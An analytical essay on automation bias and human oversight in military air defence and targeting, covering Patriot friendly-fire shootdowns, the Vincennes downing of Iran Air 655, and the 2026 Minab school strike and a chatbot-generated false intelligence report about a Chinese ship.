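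In a third incident, the pilot of an American fighter fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which then bombed a radar.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. It left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft share. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes. The ship's radar detected the aircraft almost at once, 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. The aircraft climbed steadily, stayed inside its air corridor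 and transmitted the code assigned by the control tower in transponder Mode III.

The crew first labelled Iran Air 655 "unidentified assumed hostile". Standing orders required ships to treat every track that began in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the label reflected only where the aircraft had taken off.

About three minutes after take-off, an operator's console briefly registered a Mode II signal with a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The operator had set his console to pick up signals from the distance of the airfield, and this setting did not follow the airliner unless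 he moved it by hand.

Most of what the crew observed fitted either an attacking fighter or a late airliner:

| Observation | If it was an attacking F-14 | If it was the airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Took off from Bandar Abbas | F-14s had flown from there every day for the past week | Airlines had ten flights scheduled from there that day |
| Flew towards the ship | Expected | Expected, since the ship was close to the centre line of the air corridor |
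| Flew at about 380 knots (700 km/h) | F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots | Airbuses climbed at 350 to 370 knots |
| Did not answer warnings | Expected | Plausible, since the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed |
| Did not react to the ship's fire-control radar | Possible | Expected, since airliners do not normally carry a detector for it |
| Sent a Mode II code | Expected | Not possible with the equipment Airbus supplied |
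| Kept climbing | Less likely just before an attack | Expected |

Only the information in the last two rows could have helped the crew much in telling an F-14 from an airliner. They had a false reading for one and came to believe the opposite of the truth about the other.

When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that the petty officer had described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. At the aircraft's speed, that meant losing about 1,000 feet every ten seconds. The aircraft was actually gaining roughly 200 to 300 feet in that time, so comparing two readings ten seconds apart would have revealed the mistake.

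The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and Captain Will Rogers was using his to follow the gunboats. The officer advising him on air threats had the altitude on a console in front of him but did not check it. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who had made the reports. One of the ship's guns had also jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear had thrown books and loose equipment off the desks in the room.

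Seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before that decision, and Crist estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. He ordered the launch when it was about nine miles away, and two missiles destroyed it at 13,500 feet. All 290 people aboard died.

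Crist attributed the false altitude reports to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain course of events reject information that doesn't fit. He thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also argued that the crew would have done the same without the F-14 label, since the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the standing order about tracks from Iran did more harm than either misreading.

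Errors about the aircraft persisted after the shootdown. The ship's report to its headquarters contradicted the ship's data tapes on altitude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and had been outside its normal air corridor.

### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

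In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues use Iran Air 655 as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Their source is *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also by Kahn and colleagues, which relies on a 2018 article in the magazine *Proceedings* for this point.

The official investigation doesn't support the claim. In his endorsement, Crowe wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this themselves. The system recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting in Mode III. This didn't identify the aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civil air routes. The investigation describes a rule for automatically labelling tracks as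 enemy, but the rule applied only to aircraft flying above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots.

So Aegis had not made a correct identification that the crew could have rejected. After someone entered "F-14", the label in the computer was the crew's own conclusion. Anyone who took it as confirmation would have been counting the same evidence twice.

A weaker version of the claim is true. The system held accurate altitude data that contradicted what the crew believed. But the officer who advised the captain trusted his colleagues and never looked at the data, so he didn't knowingly reject it. The F-14 label also began with an operator who believed a misleading machine reading, which is closer to automation bias than to its opposite.

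### Operating modes, doctrine and training

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services use these systems. The modes are nearly the same. (In the names of the Aegis modes, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can switch on in the software.)

| What the computer does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
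| Tracks objects, while people label them | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels the tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats, while a person decides whether to fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

The third row is a form of consent and the fourth a form of veto. Army guidance from 2002 made the fourth the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Yet as Kahn and colleagues point out, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the wrong label. The system needed human consent to fire in those cases, but the result was the same as if it had fired by itself.

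The Navy gives people more of the work of identifying a track. Several officers and sailors on an Aegis ship help with this, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and advises crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at an unknown contact. But if time is short and the correct code doesn't come back, the manual tells crews to assume that the contact is an enemy. An airliner cannot send an encrypted military code, so a crew following this advice under time pressure would treat it as hostile even if they didn't trust the equipment.

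Kahn and colleagues conclude that the services relied differently on similar machines because of doctrine, training and organisation. This is plausible, and the Patriot inquiries support it for the Army, but the comparison rests on only a few incidents from 2003 and one from 1988. The two systems also had different jobs, which may explain some of the difference in doctrine. Patriot crews in Iraq expected ballistic missiles, which are unlikely to be harmless if correctly identified, whereas the Vincennes was fighting beneath a civil air route.

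The 1991 manual also appeared three years after the accident, so it doesn't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. According to the investigation, the ship left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two of the exercises that normally precede such a deployment. In a large exercise in the Philippines, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among other traffic, and did so mainly by the encrypted code. This taught them to separate friendly military aircraft from everything else, but gave them little practice in telling an enemy fighter from an airliner, since neither would return the code.

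### What more people can add

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted their system's wrong label, while the Vincennes crew misidentified Iran Air 655 even though their system had the right data. Advice to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, and it might have helped the Vincennes operator who saw the Mode II signal. But it would not have helped the officer advising the ship's captain, because that officer should have believed his console over his colleagues. The right amount of trust therefore differed between readings, even on one ship.

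On the Vincennes, three others supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that it wasn't clear they had reached it independently. If they had all relied on the same report over the same voice circuit, their agreement added little evidence. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else disputed the F-14 label.

Rogers had tried to strengthen human judgement by moving his best air-defence officer to a seat near his own during operations in the Gulf, to watch the air picture and advise him. According to Crist, the less experienced officer who took over the original post could not provide the second check the post was meant to supply. The adviser also had to speak to headquarters by radio for the ship. The captain trusted him, but he passed on reports that neither of them had checked.

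These cases show that more human involvement doesn't always make a system safer, but they don't show that less would have been better. At 20 miles Rogers chose to wait, while a ship set to fire automatically at hostile tracks might have fired because of the crew's wrong label. A person improves the decision by looking at evidence the others have not used and by being able to stop the shot if that evidence contradicts their conclusion. Crowe similarly recommended that a senior officer confirm important reports, such as a loss of height, when they arrive just before the captain has to fire.

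### What changed afterwards

Crist promised to correct the order that labelled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and find a way to separate vital information from the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Nobody was disciplined, and the US Department of Defense told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

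A display that clearly showed an aircraft was climbing would have addressed the altitude error directly. But the changes were only plans, and neither Crowe nor Carlucci presented trials showing that crews made fewer mistakes with the new displays. The Navy later studied the accident in a research programme on decisions under stress. Kahn and colleagues report that this work pointed to the design of the Aegis screens and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. These findings help explain the accident but don't show that the changes worked.

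After the Tornado accident, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification signal with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. The cockpit warning is probably the easiest of the changes to confirm, because engineers can test it by causing each kind of failure on the ground.

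The Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted identification system, protected corridors for returning aircraft, and better links between air-defence units. It also recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support this. The Tornado shootdown suggests that control alone would achieve little, because the crew already decided whether to launch but had no reason to doubt the system's classification of the aircraft.

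A later campaign without a shootdown would be weak evidence that any of this had worked. If the rate stayed at two per 41,000 flights, a campaign of 10,000 flights would still have a 61% chance of having none. Coalition aircraft would have to make about 61,000 flights for that chance to fall below 5%.

Evidence could come much sooner from simulator exercises with planted errors, in this case friendly aircraft with dead transponders mixed with real missile tracks. Someone would also have to act on the results. Exercises had revealed the encrypted signal's poor performance long before the war, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

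## Target lists and intelligence reports in the 2026 Iran war

The American staff who prepared the first air strikes on Iran in February 2026 had days to work, whereas the Patriot and Aegis crews had about a minute. Every target also went through several reviews. But on 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The staff had mistaken it for a Revolutionary Guard facility. As with Patriot's identification signal, someone had noticed the underlying error years earlier, but it was never corrected. That spring, American forces also headed towards a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, but officials found the error before anyone boarded.

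### What is known about Minab, and from whom

Most of the public account comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously and said they could not share everything. Many other outlets have retold their account, so it can look better confirmed than it is.

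The inquiry is unpublished. It began in March on the orders of Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike. By May, Cooper was telling Congress that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, advisers to Defence Secretary Hegseth reportedly planned to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), citing The Atlantic, wrote on 22 November that there was still no official statement of the causes.

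Death tolls for the Minab school attack differ. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (ARY News, 2026) gives an earlier count of 168 students and 14 teachers. Iran's internet shutdown made such figures hard to verify from outside the country (Human Rights Watch, *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran*, 2026).

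### From the old label to the launch

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets, so the entry there kept its old label. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The Decoder describes the database, called MIDB, as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

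The New York Times found that targeting staff had used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is odd, because a commercial satellite had already photographed the football pitch by early 2019, seven years before the strike. The staff's image may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings. Or it may have shown signs of a school that nobody recognised, in which case a newer image might not have helped much.

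In the last days of February, planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. The naval division of the Revolutionary Guard was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site, along with other possible targets, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. People involved in the inquiry say the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

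The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the operation, leaving only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. That is tight but possible, since 14 analysts could give each of 1,000 targets a 20-minute review in three working days. It is unclear how many people Centcom assigned to the task or how long anyone spent on Minab.

The site then went through the later reviews, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who develop targets and match them with weapons), lawyers, commanders and finally the launch crew. Officials familiar with the inquiry say confidence in the military label stayed high throughout.

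Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual process for a fixed target chosen in advance. The target is on a list that Centcom has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can send it to software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison at Minab. The order of the steps is itself a weakness, because the tool best suited to finding a new wall runs only after a person has become suspicious.

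Specialists can also check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, a procedure called target vetting that American doctrine makes optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, so that by 2017 he could barely find people for it.

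### The civilian-harm team

The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might also have looked at the school. The Pentagon built them up after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. They map where civilians live and work around a target, estimate how many are likely to be there, and suggest less risky ways to strike. Their review was not mandatory, but it had become routine.

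Hegseth dismantled most of these teams before the war. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. A U.S. Senate *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Civilian Harm War in Iran* (2026) objects that he had also removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Cooper confirmed the Centcom cut to the Senate but said the other nine people were still working to reduce casualties (AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut from 10 employees*). A ProPublica article in Talking Points Memo reports that Centcom refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

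No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blame both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations, so restoring the nine posts alone would not have been enough. They don't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. It might have, because a team that maps civilians has to look for schools, and this one was easy to find. Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti.

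### The dispute over cause

Three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that intelligence work done by humans was to blame. Analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thinks AI probably would not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than people.

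The officials involved in the inquiry agree about the outdated intelligence, but they also say some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Those staff expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why they expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was the cause. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

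The claims about AI have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons | Senior US officials acknowledged it |
| The Minab site entered Maven with its old label and came out as a recommended target | Anonymous people involved in the inquiry |
| Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven | Anonymous officials involved in the inquiry |
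| Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | Press reports; the Pentagon has not explained how it used Claude |
| An AI system decided by itself to attack the school | No published evidence |

The acknowledgement in the first row is from *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Sources confirmed to CBS News that the U.S. military used Claude in the attack on Iran (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*), but this does not connect Claude with this target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the school.

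The former officials and the investigators can both be right. People created the false label and left it in place, and others may then have failed to question it because they thought software had already done so. That would be an error of omission, but it would differ from the laboratory cases, in which people missed events because a monitoring computer failed to report them. Some Centcom staff seem to have been waiting for an alert that Maven may have had no function to produce.

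Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 entries in a list of 1,000 are out of date. A function that catches 80% of such entries would leave four. If the function does not exist but someone believes it does, they will take the absence of warnings as evidence that only about four targets are wrong, when there are still 20.

Palantir's statement could therefore be true and still leave a problem for the people who buy and use its software. If a contract makes the customer responsible for the data, someone on the customer's side has to know this and check the data.

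Albergotti's claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is hard to accept in general. Software that compared the database with public maps might well have found the school, but Maven reportedly combined more than 150 kinds of data and still recommended the site. Catching such an error depends on whether a program receives a source that contradicts the label and whether its designers programmed it to look for contradictions.

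Cooper gave Congress a different explanation for the length of the inquiry, saying it was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site (The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*). If he is right, the old label was partly accurate, since a military site was nearby. But the missiles hit the school building and its grounds, and whoever approved the strike would still have needed to know about the children to judge whether destroying the site was worth the harm.

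According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and said that its failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the lapse was so apparent that it would be difficult to deny that the targeteers at least consciously accepted the risk to civilians. This fits poorly with the officials' account that everyone was confident the site was military, because a person who is sure of a label, even carelessly, has not consciously accepted the risk that it is wrong. The unpublished report may contain the best evidence of what each reviewer knew.

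### Why repeated reviews failed

When every reviewer catches the same share of errors and misses different ones by chance, the number left is

errors left = E × (1 − c)ⁿ

E is the number of errors at the start, c is the share each reviewer catches and n is the number of reviewers. With 50 errors and three reviewers who each catch half, about six remain (50 × 0.5³ = 6.25).

The formula holds only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that all three reviewers work from the same file, and only 25 of the 50 errors are visible in it, for example as coordinates that fall in the sea. The first reviewer catches those 25, and the other two can't find the rest because they look normal in the file. If all 50 errors look normal, the three reviews remove none of them.

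| | After one review | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| One shared file that gives away half of the errors | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| One shared file that gives away none | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first two rows are identical after one review. A commander who tested each reviewer alone would find that each one catches half of the errors, and might reasonably expect six errors to get through when 25 actually do.

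Comparing which errors two reviewers miss would show whether they are checking a target list independently. If each reviewer misses half of 50 planted errors, both should miss about 12 or 13 of the same errors if they work independently, but all 25 if they rely on the same file. An army that already plants errors in exercises could make this comparison with almost no extra work.

A fourth reviewer with the shared file would still leave 25, but one who had a new satellite image and caught half of those would leave 12 or 13. So a reviewer's source can matter more than the number of reviewers.

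Repeated approval also raises confidence. If 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong, a target has a 95% chance of being right before anyone reviews it. After three independent reviews that reject no correct targets, this rises to 99.3%. A commander who sees three approvals may assume the higher figure, but if the reviewers all relied on the same file and it contained no sign of the errors, the chance is still 95%. This may explain why confidence in the Minab label stayed so high, although the officials didn't say whether each reviewer could see the earlier approvals.

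Another likely reason is that the reviewers had different jobs. A lawyer asks whether the law permits attacking a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, and a targeteer asks which weapon would destroy it. Both can do careful work without asking whether the facility is still there, just as rule-checking software can approve a strike based on a false entry. A launch crew is even less likely to ask, since it receives the target after everyone else has approved it.

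The analyst's 2019 note, which came from inside the same government, was the separate evidence the reviewers needed. If the two systems had been linked, the first reviewer could have seen it. But a link alone might not be enough, because someone must also be obliged to deal with the note. A rule could block every target with an unresolved note until a named person had accepted or rejected the note.

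Minab also exposes a gap in the House bill's proposed requirement for a second source not generated by AI alone. An officer could confirm a site that Maven recommends by looking up its database entry. People wrote the entry, so it arguably meets the requirement, even though Maven based its recommendation on the same entry. The requirement would work better if the second source also had to be independent of the first and more recent than a set date.

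### Changes since the strike

After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven. A person familiar with the matter said the functions "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

That anonymous remark is the only public evidence that the functions work. It does not include the number of anomalies, whether any of them would have led to a wrong strike, how many false alarms the functions raise, or how many bad entries they let through.

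The functions could provide new evidence if they have access to recent images, public maps or the system that held the analyst's note. If they only reread the same database entry, they add another review of the same information, though they might still usefully flag that an image is seven years old.

Better data on civilians is the other remedy under discussion, and it seems less advanced. Some targeting experts hope for software that would automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and could pass anomalies to people for review. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, but the announcement does not show that Centcom now has a better map of schools and clinics. In October, Centcom hosted a symposium on reducing civilian harm, with technical experts and some foreign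 allies.

Checking targets against public maps would produce false alarms and miss some schools, because the maps list schools that have closed and omit others. An enemy who learned of the check could also add a false school to the map beside every launcher. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, not an automatic refusal. At Minab, a closer look would have had a good chance of identifying the school, given the entrances, the pitch and the business listing.

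Any improvement would be hard to see in the war's statistics. Cooper told senators that among more than 13,600 strikes, his command had one active investigation into civilian casualties, the one on Minab. The Contrarian's *Civilian Deaths Still Shadow Precision Warfare* adds that public reports had documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, and that Cooper acknowledged his command had not investigated them. Neither count gives an error rate, because the single investigation reflects only what Centcom chose to examine, and the 39 damaged facilities may include some hit by Israeli attacks or damaged by strikes on legitimate targets next door.

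A trial on old data would be more informative. Centcom could run the new functions on the target list from 27 February, without giving them any information about Minab, and see whether they flag the school and how many other sites they flag. Analysts with new images would then check the flagged sites and a random sample of the rest. If 2% of the unflagged entries were wrong, a sample of 150 would contain three wrong entries on average and have only about a 5% chance of containing none. The trial would take a few weeks at most, and the results could be kept secret from everyone but the congressional committees asking for the report.

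### The Chinese ship

The error at Minab began with a human record, but another error in the same war began with a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report, circulated across the American military in the spring, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

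The fullest retelling is Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

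Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

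That source was guessing about the war, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic quarrel. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

The second use of AI, to rewrite the finding as a standard report, probably did as much harm as the first. Many officers would hesitate to launch aircraft because of a chatbot's answer, but a standard report looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. The rewriting added no evidence about the cargo and removed the clearest sign that nobody had checked the finding. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report had the same format as any other, and commanders treated it as accurate.

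The mixture of public information and secret intercepts could also mislead readers by making the claim seem corroborated. If neither source identified the cargo as nuclear and only the chatbot drew that conclusion, the claim had no independent support. An officer would have had to check what each source contained.

The officials caught the error by tracing the claim to its source. Once they knew that the identification came from a chatbot, they could compare its answer with the intelligence it had used. Rereading the report for plausibility would have achieved little, because a Chinese ship carrying nuclear components was probably what some readers feared most during a war over Iran's nuclear programme. A reviewer who traced the military label at Minab in the same way would have found an old entry and an old image, and might then have asked for a new image.

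It is unclear what prompted the officials to check the report. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on which checks the report had passed before forces prepared to board. If a rule required someone to examine the source before any boarding, the rule worked, although late, but if the check happened only because one officer was curious, the next false report may get through. Experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* say that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output.

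The circumstances also made a second look more likely. The operation was against a single ship, it carried obvious diplomatic risks, and sending aircraft and a boarding team took time. The staff who prepared the strikes on Iran had more than 1,000 targets, few of which would have stood out. The report about the ship was recent, so its author could still explain where the claim came from, whereas the person who first labelled the compound at Minab may have left the service long ago.

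Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, and several sources said that younger analysts especially trust the tools too readily (Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*). These are impressions. The experiments on automation bias don't establish whether younger analysts are more trusting, but they do support the concern about haste, at least when people see the machine's advice before forming their own judgment.

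A rule could require every intelligence report to state the origin of each main claim, such as "cargo identified by a chatbot; no analyst has compared this with the manifest". The first reader would then know what the officials learned when aircraft were already in the air. These statements would have to come from a log that the software keeps automatically, because an analyst in a hurry may leave them out, and an AI system that writes the report may get them wrong.

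One source said that this was not the only AI error of its kind in the intelligence agencies, but nobody has published a count. Any count would also depend on whether the errors were discovered. A boarding party that opened the containers would have found that the report was false, but a missile that hits an empty warehouse leaves much less evidence. Unless someone goes back to check, the strike may stay in the records as a success.
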